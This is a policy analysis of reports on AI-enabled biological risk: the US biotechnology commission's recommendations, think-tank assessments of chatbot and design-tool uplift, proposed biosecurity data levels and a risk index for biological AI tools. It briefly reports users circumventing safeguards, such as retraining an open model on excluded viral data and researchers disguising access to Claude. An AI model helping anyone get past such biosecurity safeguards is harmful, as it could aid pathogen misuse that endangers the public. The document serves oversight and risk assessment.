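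In January 2024 the commission followed up with four short papers on "AIxBio", its term for the use of AI in biotechnology. NSCEB's *Introduction to AI and Biotech* (2024) described how AI helps researchers interpret genetic code, analyse medical and farm images and run automated experiments. NSCEB's *Emerging Technologies* (2024) added examples, many from medicine, where American investment had been greatest.

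The last paper in the series, NSCEB's *Policy Options for AIxBio*, predicted a breakthrough soon and noted that companies in the United States, China and elsewhere were pursuing a "ChatGPT moment" for biological design tools. One option was a regular intelligence assessment of future risks from AI in biology. Staff wrote the paper with advice from the commissioners, and NSCEB (2024) presented the options as ideas under consideration rather than official recommendations.

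The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security sent the commission a response in April 2024. In this period, the centre generally held that governments should, at a minimum, govern AI models that could help someone start a pandemic. The commission did not adopt that position. None of its 49 recommendations would require anyone to test an AI model for dangerous biological capabilities or limit who can use one. The closest is a proposal for a new federal body to test "advanced tools" for weaknesses. These tools might include AI models, although the commission did not say so. The final report does call for enforced screening of DNA orders, but many biosecurity groups wanted this, so its inclusion is not evidence of the centre's influence.

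That spring, a bipartisan group of senators published a roadmap for AI policy. In NSCEB's press release *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Applauds Bipartisan Driving US Innovation*, the commission welcomed the roadmap and promised legislative proposals on biological data for training AI, contact between government and industry, and continuing risk assessments. NSCEB's *Driving AIxBio Innovation Through Data* (2024), a staff paper published in June, argued that generating more data might not be enough, because researchers also need common standards to find and use it.

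The proposals on data grew into a large part of the final report, while those on AI risk shrank. The staff had suggested regular intelligence assessments of AI and biology. NSCEB instead recommended that intelligence agencies periodically brief Congress on the resources they need to analyse threats from biotechnology in general. The proposed federal body would also look continually for emerging risks, so the staff's idea remained in a broader and vaguer form.

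### Misuse, gene synthesis and research oversight

The final report says little about how AI might help someone do harm. The commission drew the connection most directly in the executive summary, in a scenario about microbes that eat away at bridges and buildings, where biotechnology "supercharged by AI" gives adversaries the means to cause chaos. Elsewhere it asked readers to imagine an adversary who engineers untraceable new pathogens or toxins. The commission used these scenarios as illustrations and did not estimate how likely they are or how much AI would contribute.

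In its section on biotechnology's harms, NSCEB argued that biosecurity policies, which have traditionally controlled access to known pathogens, have to change now that researchers can edit genes, order synthetic ones and design proteins with AI. The government relies heavily on lists of dangerous organisms. These lists work when the danger is already understood, but a new design may not be on any of them. This is close to the National Academies committee's concern about redesigned toxins, although the commission did not examine what existing tools can do.

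The commission found that responsibility for gene synthesis was spread across the Department of Health and Human Services, the FBI and the White House. The government had taken 13 years to update its screening guidance, and the standards were still voluntary in February 2025, even though the industry wanted enforceable ones. The commission wanted a single body to enforce screening, but did not specify which sequences suppliers should check or what penalties they would face.

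The commission made a similar criticism of research oversight. Several agencies inspect the same laboratories and ask the same questions on different schedules. When research advances faster than the rules, scientists and officials resort to a moratorium, which stops harmless work along with dangerous work. It took ten years to modernise oversight of research that could make pathogens more dangerous.

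The formal recommendation from NSCEB is only that Congress must tell the executive branch to promote biotechnology that is safe, secure and responsible. The substance is in the discussion that follows, where the commission offered "one solution", a new body in the Department of Commerce with five responsibilities:

1. It would identify emerging risks, partly through a system in which scientists could report problems without blame.
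2. It would fund research on safety and security, including machine learning that judges how worrying an unfamiliar sequence is.
3. It would develop best practices and encourage laboratories to adopt them.
4. It would take over existing policies, enforce gene synthesis screening and license the laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens.
5. It would work with other countries on standards.

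This is a serious proposal, and the licensing system alone would be a large change, but the choice of department is more questionable. The commission picked Commerce because it has a culture of promoting innovation and includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards. But a regulator inside a department that promotes an industry may be slow to restrain it. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in the 1970s, largely over this conflict.

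The commission also complained that the current system puts an "undue burden" on researchers. Yet it acknowledged that the government does not routinely evaluate its safeguards, and so does not know how much they hinder innovation or improve safety. Without that information, it is hard to know whether the burden is undue.

### Biological data as a strategic resource

The commission was most specific about data. It used AlphaFold as the example to follow, because the protein database it was trained on had strict rules on quality and on how scientists described each entry. Most American biological data are much messier. A researcher who wants to combine datasets from several agencies may spend months cleaning them before training a model.

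NSCEB recommended four remedies:

- The Department of Energy would build a "Web of Biological Data", a single point of entry to federally funded datasets and eventually to others.
- NIST would define "AI-ready" data and then help agencies make it a condition of federal funding for large datasets. The commission proposed $640 million for NIST's wider work on biological standards over five years.
- The Department of the Interior would sequence plants, animals and microbes on public land, starting with five national parks.
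- The National Science Foundation would pay for at least five new "cloud labs", automated laboratories that scientists control remotely.

AI-ready data would have to include machine-readable descriptions, experimental controls and raw measurements, in a form that researchers can combine with other datasets. The data would also have to be accessible to software within a year of collection.

A month earlier, the National Academies committee had also called biological data a strategic asset, but it had made data linking viral sequences to virulence a trigger for a new risk assessment. The commission sought much the same kind of knowledge. The first step in its $5 billion research programme to make biology "predictably engineerable" is to work out how an organism's genes produce its physical characteristics, which in a pathogen include how sick it makes people.

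The commission planned for the data network to have access controls from the beginning, which managers would set according to how sensitive each dataset is. In its chapter on keeping data from China, it defined "sensitive biological data" as data that could identify a person or group of people. Its examples of sensitive non-human data were manufacturing conditions and farm yields, which companies may want to keep secret. Measurements of what makes a virus more harmful fit neither the definition nor the examples. The commission advised "special consideration" for data on what biological systems do, but did not say what that would involve.

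The network's managers could close this gap fairly easily by reviewing the few datasets on dangerous pathogens before connecting them and limiting access to approved scientists. The commission's design is arguably a better basis for managed access than the scattered public databases it would bring together, but someone would have to decide to use it for that purpose.

The recommendation on cloud labs has a similar problem. The commission proposed a national network of these labs and explained the phases of funding, but it said nothing about checking users. Carter and colleagues had wanted laboratories for hire to check their customers.

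### How many recommendations concern misuse

Sorting the 49 recommendations by their main purpose gives the following count. The numbers in the last column are the commission's own.

| Main purpose | Number | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Promote industry, research, skills or trade | 27 | 2.1a–2.3b, 3.2a–d, 4.1a–d, 4.3a–c, 5.2a–5.3a, 6.1a–e |
| Improve the government's own expertise and coordination | 7 | 1.1a–1.3a, 3.2e, 5.1a–c |
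| Protect American technology, data and supply chains, mainly from China | 8 | 2.4a–2.5d, 3.3a, 4.2a, 5.3b |
| Reduce misuse or prepare for it | 7 | 3.1a, 3.3b–d, 4.4a, 6.2a–b |

The last group is broad and includes ethical principles for the American military, war games that feature biotechnology, export controls and work on international standards. Only recommendation 4.4a, the basis for the proposed Commerce Department body, deals directly with safeguards for laboratories, researchers and DNA suppliers inside the United States.

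A count like this gives a new regulator and a fellowship programme equal weight, so it somewhat exaggerates the imbalance. The commission gave 18 recommendations, including 4.4a, top priority by writing that Congress "must" act. Some of the industrial proposals would also help with defence. For example, factories that can scale up production quickly could make medicines during an outbreak, deliberate or not. The commission left the wider subject of biological defence to other bodies, including the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an independent panel that covers natural threats as well.

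The commission's main funding request was for at least $15 billion over five years to draw private capital into biotechnology.

### China first

The commission's central claim is that China has made biotechnology a priority for 20 years and is close to dominating it. CSIS's *Understanding the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Report* opens with this warning. The commission believes that if the United States does not respond within three years, it may never recover.

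In 2010, American researchers published 45 per cent of the most-cited papers in synthetic biology and Chinese researchers published 13 per cent. By 2023, the American share had fallen to 7 per cent and the Chinese share had risen to 60 per cent. In a 2024 industry survey, 79 per cent of the American biopharmaceutical companies surveyed relied on Chinese contractors for at least some manufacturing.

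These figures support concern about competition and supply chains, but they reveal little about the danger of biological weapons. The commission did not explain how it arrived at the three-year deadline, and it was inconsistent about who is ahead. In the opening letter, the chair and vice chair wrote that the United States is falling behind in key areas, while a later chapter says the country still "enjoys the global lead". Both can be true if the lead is broad and the losses are in particular fields, but the difference matters a good deal to a claim that time is running out.

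NSCEB's main concern is China, and it puts dependence on foreign medicines, stolen technology and enhanced soldiers ahead of weapons programmes. The weapons programmes it discusses are mostly those of states. It cited the State Department's assessments that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological programmes and that some Chinese research may violate the Biological Weapons Convention. It briefly acknowledges terrorists and lone attackers but hardly mentions the threat of novices using chatbots, which dominated the debate at RAND and in the AI companies.

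The commission's focus on states is defensible because states are better able than amateurs to exploit a new design tool. But the commission did not ask which AI tools would help a state programme, or how much.

Among data risks, the commission worried most about China obtaining Americans' genomic data. People concerned about misuse worry more about datasets that link a virus's genes to its virulence, regardless of who holds them.

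There is a reasonable case for putting leadership first. The commission says countries that master AI and biotechnology will "get to shape how these technologies are used". If most of the world's DNA suppliers and automated laboratories were in countries that require screening, an attacker would have fewer ways to avoid it. The United States cannot impose its rules on a market that Chinese firms control. China already takes part in 200 more technical committees at the International Organization for Standardization than the United States does, so it may write standards that everyone else has to follow. A strong industry can also produce vaccines faster. Congress is more likely to pass a biosecurity measure as part of a plan to beat China than on its own.

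In its *Position on National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Final Report* (2025), the Federation of American Scientists endorsed all the commission's recommendations two days after the report was published, citing innovation, competitiveness and economic benefits. Bills on a national coordination office and on AI-ready data followed. Commissioner Ro Khanna spoke in favor of the data bill, according to ECO Magazine's *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act Introduced to Support US Leadership*.

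Leadership makes safeguards possible but does not guarantee them, which weakens the argument. By the commission's own account, the United States has led biotechnology since the 1970s, yet in early 2025 it still had voluntary screening, duplicated inspections and guidance that took more than a decade to update. More leadership would not obviously have fixed any of these problems. A race also gives companies and officials a reason to put off anything that slows them down, and the commission described unexpected pauses mainly as a burden on innovators.

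The commission's strategy to "slow China down" also makes cooperation harder. One of its four principles is to work on biosafety and biosecurity with other countries, "including China where prudent", but none of its 49 recommendations sets out how the US and Chinese governments would work together to prevent misuse. A pandemic that began with a laboratory or a DNA supplier in either country would reach the other.

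The commission could have kept its emphasis on competition and still given misuse more weight by recommending conditions on federal funding. For example, Congress could fund only cloud labs that verify their users, or pay for pathogen datasets only after someone has assessed the risk of releasing them. These conditions would do little to slow American companies and would make the claim that leadership brings safety more credible.

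## Reports from CNAS, CSIS and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security

CNAS, CSIS and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security each tried to identify which AI capabilities would help someone build a biological weapon, a question the congressional commission said little about. They drew mostly on other people's experiments, AI companies' tests of their own models, and the history of biological weapons, then reasoned about what AI might do next.

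### Why biological attacks have been rare

Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers of CNAS examined whether the warnings about AI and bioweapons were true. They cited Harris's warning and one from Rishi Sunak, Britain's prime minister in 2023, who feared that only a "small window" remained before AI transformed what bioterrorists could do. In August 2024 they concluded that AI had so far affected biological risk only marginally, but that its potential effect was very large. They called it "a fool's errand" to try to predict exactly how and when the worst risks would develop.

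The Soviet Union had a vast biological weapons programme, but CNAS thought a large attack by a state was unlikely in the near term because biological weapons are hard to aim and may infect the attacker's own soldiers and citizens. Terrorists, cults and lone attackers have tried repeatedly with little success, which CNAS attributed to the difficulty of making and handling the agents.

The risk may be higher than this record suggests. Jeff Alstott, formerly of the National Security Council, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2023 that classified records contain "fairly recent close-ish calls" with groups that wanted to use biological weapons on a large scale. Readers without a security clearance can't check this claim. CNAS also thought officials had underestimated the risk of accidents by well-meaning scientists, since high-risk laboratories and dangerous incidents are becoming more common.

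Much of the CNAS case relies on the inference that attacks have failed because they are difficult, so a tool that makes them easier would lead to more successful ones. The historical record fits this explanation, but it also fits the possibility that hardly anyone wants to carry out such an attack. Which explanation is right affects how much danger AI could add. If ten groups attempt an attack each decade and each has a 2 per cent chance of success, an average of 0.2 attacks succeed per decade. One group with a 20 per cent chance produces the same average. If an AI system guaranteed success, there would be ten successful attacks a decade in the first case and one in the second.

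*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from GovAI, a research organisation that studies how to govern AI, models the risk with six separate parameters. They cover how many actors have the resources and the intent, how often they succeed technically and operationally, how likely an attack is to become an epidemic, and how many people might die. The researchers estimated the effect of AI from case studies, a forecasting survey and expert interviews. Some of the inputs are still educated guesses, but critics can see which guess most affects the result.

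### What CNAS would watch for

CNAS named four areas where progress would change the risk most. The first two would mainly help people who lack expertise, and the other two would mainly help governments and other advanced actors.

| Area to watch | Why progress would matter |
|---|---|
| AI models' instructions for advanced experiments | A model could supply missing knowledge and explain why an experiment failed |
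| Cloud labs and laboratory automation | An attacker would need less practical skill |
| Research on why some people are genetically more susceptible to a disease | A weapon aimed at particular groups would be more attractive to a state |
| Precise engineering of viruses | A state could control a weapon's effects better, or someone could make a virus more destructive |

The last area could affect states' incentives in opposite ways. According to CNAS, states hold back from biological weapons because they can't control them. Greater precision would weaken that restraint, while a more contagious virus would probably strengthen it, because the virus would be even harder to keep away from the attacker's own population. An apocalyptic cult would not share that concern. CNAS described targeted weapons as speculative and accepted that scientists might never solve the technical problems.

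The report's more urgent concern was that chatbots might soon help terrorists obtain an agent. As evidence, it cited four studies from 2023 and early 2024, including those by RAND and OpenAI, which found no statistically significant benefit. These results support the judgment that AI's effect was marginal at the time, but they only weakly support the concern that this might soon change, because testing one generation of models can't show how fast the next will improve.

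Later trials partly support the forecast. LLMs substantially helped novices with computer-based biology problems. CNAS was particularly worried about AI help with troubleshooting, which would speed up the design–build–test–learn cycle. There is less evidence for this, because Active Site's laboratory trial was too small to show whether LLMs helped novices finish the work.

CNAS called for stronger screening by cloud labs and DNA suppliers, regular tests of general AI models that cover every stage of a biological attack, and biological defences that can adapt quickly. It also called for investment in technical safeguards such as "unlearning" (removing dangerous knowledge from a model after training). It suggested that, in the long term, the government might license a narrow set of biological design tools if potentially catastrophic capabilities began to appear.

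Waiting for a catastrophic capability to appear before requiring licenses keeps the burden on ordinary researchers low. But if a developer had already published the first tool with that capability, a licensing system that Congress created in response would come too late to control that tool.

### A century of falling barriers

CNAS treated the difficulty of building biological weapons as the main protection against terrorists. A year later, Georgia Adamson and Gregory Allen of CSIS argued that this protection had been weakening for almost a century and that AI would weaken it faster.

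They cited four cases as evidence. During the Second World War, the American biological weapons programme employed about 4,500 people and cost $60 million, and Japan's employed about 3,000. In the 1990s, Aum Shinrikyo completed many of the steps toward a biological weapon with fewer than two dozen technical members and a budget in the millions. In 2017, two Canadian scientists re-created an extinct animal virus for about $100,000, using DNA ordered from a commercial supplier.

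The numbers fall steeply, but the cases aren't comparable. The wartime programmes tried to produce weapons that armies could use. Aum's biological attacks failed. The Canadians were experts doing medical research, and they didn't need to produce the virus in quantity or deliver it to anyone. The series supports only the narrower claim that making a known virus in a laboratory has become much cheaper. Under the 2018 framework, this raises concern about the usability of the technology but provides little evidence about usability as a weapon. None of these people used AI, so the cases can't show how much further AI will lower the barriers.

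For chatbots, CSIS relied mainly on developers' reports about their own models. In February 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. One Anthropic employee using Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91 per cent in a trial of attack planning. The company had set 80 per cent as a sign of serious danger, though the average participant scored below that level. In a separate test by outside researchers, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 per cent of expert virologists at troubleshooting laboratory protocols. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had "absolutely no blocks" against giving out such information.

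This evidence varies in quality. The virology test compared a model with experts, so it measured the model's knowledge but not what a beginner could do with it. The 91 per cent score came from one person who worked for the developer. Amodei was describing a competitor's product, but outsiders could test his claim because DeepSeek publishes its models.

CSIS made a stronger case when it explained why earlier reassurances were out of date. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a December 2024 review that found little added risk from chatbots, had cited safety tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran in the first half of that year. By the summer of 2025, both companies had revised their assessments and tightened their safeguards.

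But CSIS also predicted a near future in which policymakers have to worry about individuals with "little technical background". The Active Site trial, in which very few novices finished the central tasks, gives this only modest support. The suspicious cases that Anthropic reported in September 2026 involved researchers rather than beginners. These researchers, some of them at state institutions, had disguised how they were reaching Claude. According to *Bird Flu Returns as Ebola Persists* (2026), in the biosecurity newsletter Pandora Report, some security experts found the cases alarming, while the virologist Kristian Andersen thought much of the work resembled ordinary virology.

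### Forecasting design tools from their growth

CSIS agreed with the National Academies committee that existing biological tools could not design a pandemic pathogen, but objected to the emphasis on current limits. Its main example was Evo 2, a model from the nonprofit Arc Institute, Stanford University and the chip company Nvidia, released a year after the original Evo. Evo 2's developers trained it on 30 times as much data, and it can process more than eight times as much genetic sequence at once. A biosecurity expert told CSIS that better datasets would "inevitably" remove the main bottleneck and that the tools would improve substantially within three to five years.

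Growth in a model's size or data is a poor measure of whether it can design something dangerous. In the scenario CSIS used to illustrate the threat, someone designs a strain of bird flu that is both very lethal and very contagious. A model would have to control two complicated traits at once, and training on more ordinary genomes may not give it that ability. CSIS also cited estimates from the research institute Epoch AI that the computing power behind the leading biological tools grew nearly 21-fold a year between 2017 and 2021, but growth has since slowed to two- or threefold a year.

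CSIS was right that the limits of early 2025 would not last long for whole viral genomes. The AI-designed phages appeared in September 2025, and *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a later paper on reviewing such research before it begins, reports concern that similar methods might work on small viruses with pandemic potential. But nobody has publicly shown a tool that can do what the bird flu scenario requires.

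Some of the agreement on this point comes from a shared pool of experts. CSIS supported its forecast with an August 2024 paper from Johns Hopkins, Stanford and Fordham researchers, and thanked Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins and Jaime Yassif of NTI for help with its draft.

### The gaps CSIS found in American policy

The first gap is that the few safeguards developers use are easy to undo. Within weeks of the original Evo's release, other scientists had further trained the public copy on a family of human viruses that its developers had left out of its training data. Because the family was harmless, the episode showed that users can reverse the safeguard, but not whether the result could be dangerous.

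CSIS also shared the commission's worry that DNA screening relies on lists of known dangers. The federal list of the most tightly regulated pathogens and toxins has 63 entries, and adding the items subject to export controls brings the total to about 150.

The AI Action Plan gave NIST and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) a leading role in testing AI models for biological dangers, but the president's budget proposal for 2026 would have cut NIST's funding by $325 million, or nearly 30 per cent.

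CSIS therefore made three recommendations:

- Congress should fund NIST and CAISI in proportion to their responsibilities.
- CAISI should test the most capable biological tools, with help from other federal agencies and AI safety institutes abroad.
- The White House and federal agencies should plan a standard screening system that uses AI to predict what an ordered sequence would do.

The second recommendation would extend federal testing to models from universities and nonprofits. CAISI had recently narrowed its focus to commercial systems, which might exclude Evo 2. CSIS would select models by measures such as computing power and training dataset size, to spare smaller projects. These measures are easy to administer, but a small model trained on the right data could be more dangerous than a large general one.

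The screening system would sort orders into four levels of risk. Low-risk orders would go ahead without delay, while an order at the highest level would trigger a halt in production and an alert to the government. CSIS suggested that a prediction of pandemic-scale harm with at least 80 per cent confidence might qualify for the highest level. Even if the model's confidence estimates were accurate, up to one in five halted orders would be harmless.

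The larger difficulty is that a model that can recognise a new pandemic virus from its sequence would also be very useful to someone trying to design one. CSIS acknowledged this and suggested keeping the model on a secure government cloud, where suppliers could submit orders without holding a copy. It asked only for a plan because it accepted that current AI isn't good enough.

### Pandemics first

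The Johns Hopkins centre narrowed the problem much further. In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) argued that researchers should not test whether a chatbot helps with "bioweapons planning", because the phrase is ambiguous and the question is hard to put to a model that works with genetic sequences. They wanted developers to ask instead whether a model would enable, speed up or simplify work that could cause a pandemic in people, or a comparable disaster among animals, plants or the wider environment. This question also covers accidents, since it applies regardless of the user's intention.

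The peer-reviewed version, *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025), is more explicit about what testers should leave for later. Its definition covers only things that can spread, which excludes the redesign of toxins, a task the National Academies committee thought existing tools could already do. Leaving toxins for later is defensible if testers have little time and money, because a pandemic could kill far more people. Governments would still need someone else to watch toxins.

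For their list of capabilities, Pannu and colleagues started from seven kinds of laboratory result that American research policy already treated as risky:

- making an agent more harmful
- defeating immunity or vaccines
- resisting treatment or avoiding detection
- making an agent more stable or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making a population more susceptible
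- re-creating an extinct agent

They then described what an AI model might contribute to each. For example, under resistance and detection they included a model that designs sequences to get past DNA screening. Like the 2018 committee, they preferred capabilities to a list of named pathogens because they thought a list might give officials a false sense of security. They still thought lists were useful for controlling access to physical organisms.

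The 2024 paper surveys what twelve AI developers had made public by March of that year. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a detailed method for biological tests and specific thresholds for action. Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft had disclosed a little, and the other six had disclosed nothing. Pannu and colleagues wanted developers to test models before release against thresholds chosen in advance, and to state before training what they would do if a model crossed one. They thought DNA screening was necessary but not enough.

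They didn't say where the thresholds should be, and admitted that it is hard to quantify how much a model must speed up dangerous work before the speedup matters. Most of the capabilities were also still prospective. In the 2025 version, Pannu and colleagues counted only one of their examples, the design of viral variants that evade immunity, as fully achieved and scientifically validated. Wang, Huot and colleagues (2026), in *Without safeguards, AI-Biology integration risks accelerating future pandemics*, reviewed the use of protein models in laboratory work and in studies of viral evolution, and also concluded that faster design creates new risks of misuse. Like the Johns Hopkins papers, theirs is a survey of what the tools can do and doesn't measure how much the tools would help an attacker.

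### Keeping dangerous data out of training

By 2026 researchers at the centre were proposing to control biological data before anyone trains a model on it. Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026), on the podcast *Scaling Laws*, traced the idea to a conference held fifty years after the 1975 meeting at Asilomar, California, where scientists discussed the dangers of combining DNA from different organisms. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls after the anniversary conference. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, then set out the case for them. Its co-authors included Michael Imperiale, whose National Academies committee had preferred open data and monitoring a year earlier.

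*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, a companion workshop paper by Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could learn from them.

| Level | What the data could teach a model |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms |
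| 2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause pandemics among animals |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility and virulence, in virus families likely to infect people |
| 4 | How variants become worse than natural strains, in virus families that could cause human pandemics |

Level 0 data would stay open. At the highest levels, approved scientists would work inside a secure computing system, much as they do with the health data in All of Us, and take away only results that someone had checked. Existing systems of this kind have not been used to train very large AI models. At other levels, data holders could use audit logs, download limits or decoy records that reveal an intruder. The controls would apply to newly created data. Pannu told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that the concern was not about standard versions of ChatGPT and Claude.

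The proposal depends on the inference that a model trained without the data will lack the capability. Bloomfield and colleagues had some direct evidence for this. ESM3, a protein model, did noticeably worse on tests about viruses when its developers left viral proteins out of its training data. Evo 2, trained without the viruses that infect complex organisms, was poor at predicting how mutations affect human viruses. When some of the same researchers gave it sequences from human viruses, it got better at predicting others it had not seen, and at identifying variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity.

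These experiments show that training data matter, and they are better evidence than either think tank had for its forecasts about design tools. But the experiments mostly concern sequences, which belong at level 1. The strictest controls would cover measurements of what viruses do, and none of the three experiments tested whether withholding those measurements would make a model less capable. Large collections of viral sequences are already public, so rules for new data would not prevent someone from retraining Evo 2 in the same way.

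Bloomfield and colleagues raised part of this objection themselves. They assumed a model needs measurements of a virus's behaviour because biology is too complicated to predict from genes alone. But they pointed out that some models, including the one behind the phages, predict from sequences how well a virus will do, and that they would need to revise their levels if larger models can learn enough that way. They called the levels hypotheses and asked for experiments that add or remove particular datasets.

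In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia researcher raised the concern that the framework might have restricted much of the data scientists everywhere needed on a dangerous new human virus in early 2020. The workshop paper recommends that officials lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. This would have helped once governments recognised the emergency. But in the first days, when a cluster of unexplained pneumonia might have proved minor, someone would have had to decide that the outbreak was already significant, and a cautious official could easily have waited.

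## How CLTR and RAND Europe score individual biological tools

The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, published by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) and RAND Europe in 2025, sorts 57 leading tools by how urgently they need investigation. It grades finished tools, whereas Bloomfield and colleagues graded biological data by what an AI model might learn from them. The index builds on work that CLTR began in 2023.

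### From steps to capabilities

In 2023 CLTR published *Understanding AI-Facilitated Biological Weapon Development*, by Sophie Rose and Cassidy Nelson. In *Report launch*, a post introducing the work, they worried that people might either overstate the threat or fail to notice it. To be more specific about where AI could help, they considered each step in a weapon's development separately, from malicious intention to deliberate release.

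*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* summarises a similar chain that Nelson and Anders Sandberg published in 2020. Someone forms a harmful intention and then a biological idea, turns the idea into data such as a genome, turns the data into a living organism, tests it and disperses it. Breaking the process into these steps shows who could intervene and when. For example, a DNA supplier can stop someone from turning data into a living organism, but can't stop them from forming the idea.

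The chain is less useful for showing how one step affects another, such as when a better design tool reduces the laboratory testing that follows.

Rose and Nelson also divided biological tools into groups and asked what each group could do, how mature those abilities were and which uses carried a high risk of misuse. In a later CLTR paper, *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, Smith, Rose and colleagues recommended that Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) track these abilities and risks across the whole range of tools by regularly reviewing the scientific literature and consulting experts. They thought it was not yet practical to assess biological tools with evaluations, the direct tests that developers and governments run on chatbots.

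Such tests would be difficult to design and run. Testers can ask any chatbot the same questions, but they can't use the same test for a model that predicts protein shapes and one that writes DNA sequences. Finding out whether a dangerous design works could also require making it.

Regulators of chatbots can look first at the models that took the most computing power to train. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* describes it as an open question whether computing power predicts the risk from biological tools at all. The largest training runs for biology-specific models use roughly a hundredth of the computing power of frontier AI training, according to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, so a threshold set for chatbots would miss all of them. Progress in biological models also seems to depend more on data than on computing power.

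Reading the literature avoids this, but assessors then depend on what developers choose to publish, and developers have reasons to present their tools favourably. Smith and colleagues also wanted research on safeguards and voluntary guidelines for developers. They thought it was too early for regulation because nobody understood the risks or remedies well enough to decide what the rules should cover.

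### How the index works

Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a presentation for the Asia Centre for Health Security, described the procedure in six steps.

1. The researchers divided the field into eight categories: protein engineering; small biomolecule design; viral vector design (for the viruses that deliver gene therapies); genetic modification and genome design; prediction of pathogen properties; prediction of how pathogens interact with their hosts; immune system modelling and vaccine design; and the design, simulation and automation of experiments.
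2. They searched for tools. The scientific literature yielded 890, suggestions from experts 196 and a targeted search 45, for a total of 1,131.
3. They picked out 367 tools that might be at the frontier and reduced these to 57 finalists, chosen to cover a variety of tasks, designs and misuse-relevant capabilities.
4. They described the landscape, including when and where the tools appeared and which steps of the risk chain they affected.
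5. They assessed each finalist's misuse-relevant capabilities, its maturity and its availability.
6. They combined these assessments into a composite score, which placed the tool in one of three action categories.

A misuse-relevant capability is something a tool does that could help someone cause harm, whatever its developer intended. Maturity is roughly how well developed the tool is, and availability is how easily people can obtain it.

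| Action category | Colour in RAND's summary | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended action | Red | 13 | 23% |
| Consider action | Amber | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action required | None given | 29 | 51% |

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* calls for case-by-case follow-up of tools rated Amber. Several Red tools have functions such as predicting which mutations might let a pandemic pathogen escape immunity. Vaccine designers want those predictions too, so a Red rating is better read as a reason to examine a tool closely than as a judgment that nobody should have it. The composite score leaves out benefits, and Zakaria listed cost–benefit analysis among the improvements for future assessments.

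The score also leaves out much of what the 2018 framework covered. A tool's maturity and availability are little help in judging whether an attacker could produce and deliver an agent, or whether health agencies could cope with the result. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on how AI models refuse dangerous biology questions, mentions a separate RAND scoring tool that combines the abilities of the people involved with the risks of particular biological changes. Using the two together would assess the risk more fully than using either alone.

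### Scoring an invented tool

ThermoFit, an imaginary tool, predicts which changes will help a protein stay stable at high temperatures. The numbers in this example are also invented, because Zakaria presented the index's categories without the points or cut-offs behind them. Suppose assessors rate each of the three properties from 1 to 5 and add the ratings. A total of 7 or less means no immediate action, 8 to 10 means consider action, and 11 or more means recommended action.

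ThermoFit scores a middling 3 for misuse-relevant capability because its method works on any protein, harmful or not. It scores 4 for maturity. It scores 2 for availability because at first only registered users can access it, through a website.

| Situation | Capability | Maturity | Availability | Total | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered users only | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | Consider action |
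| The developer publishes the full model | 3 | 4 | 5 | 12 | Recommended action |
| It stays restricted, and laboratory tests show that its predictions are often wrong | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 | No immediate action |

Publishing the model moves ThermoFit up a category, although its predictions are no better than before. The higher category makes sense if the index is meant to show which tools officials should examine, since more people can now misuse ThermoFit, but it would be misleading as a measure of what the tool can do.

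A tool's category depends on how its ratings are combined as well as on the ratings themselves. If they are added, a tool with almost no harmful capability could score 1 for capability and 5 each for maturity and availability, and its total of 11 would wrongly put it in the top category. Multiplying the ratings doesn't solve the problem, because this tool would score 25, higher than the restricted version of ThermoFit at 24. A sensible index needs something like a minimum capability rating for the top category, so that maturity and availability alone can't put a tool there.

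### What the percentages mean

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that 61.5 per cent of the tools in the top category, or eight of 13, were fully open source. With so few tools, reclassifying one of the eight would change the percentage by nearly eight points. The review lists 1,107 tools found rather than 1,131, but the same number of finalists.

Availability also counts towards the composite score, so open tools were more likely to reach the top category. The 61.5 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence that developers of dangerous tools are unusually careless, though it is still useful to officials who want to know how many worrying tools can no longer be withdrawn.

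The analysis found no correlation between misuse-relevant capabilities and accessibility. This is the better evidence on whether developers generally restricted the tools with the most potential for harm, because such restrictions would have made the more capable tools harder to get. However, with a sample of 57, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.26 in either direction to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the analysis could have missed a weak tendency.

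The 13 Red tools make up 23 per cent of the finalists, but this share cannot be applied to all biological tools, because the researchers chose the finalists from the frontier of the field and for variety, not at random. The Red tools are about 1 per cent of all those found, but that figure does not estimate the share of dangerous tools either, because 310 tools on the shortlist never received a score. *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the 23 per cent only to the highest-performing tools.

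### How many models carry safeguards

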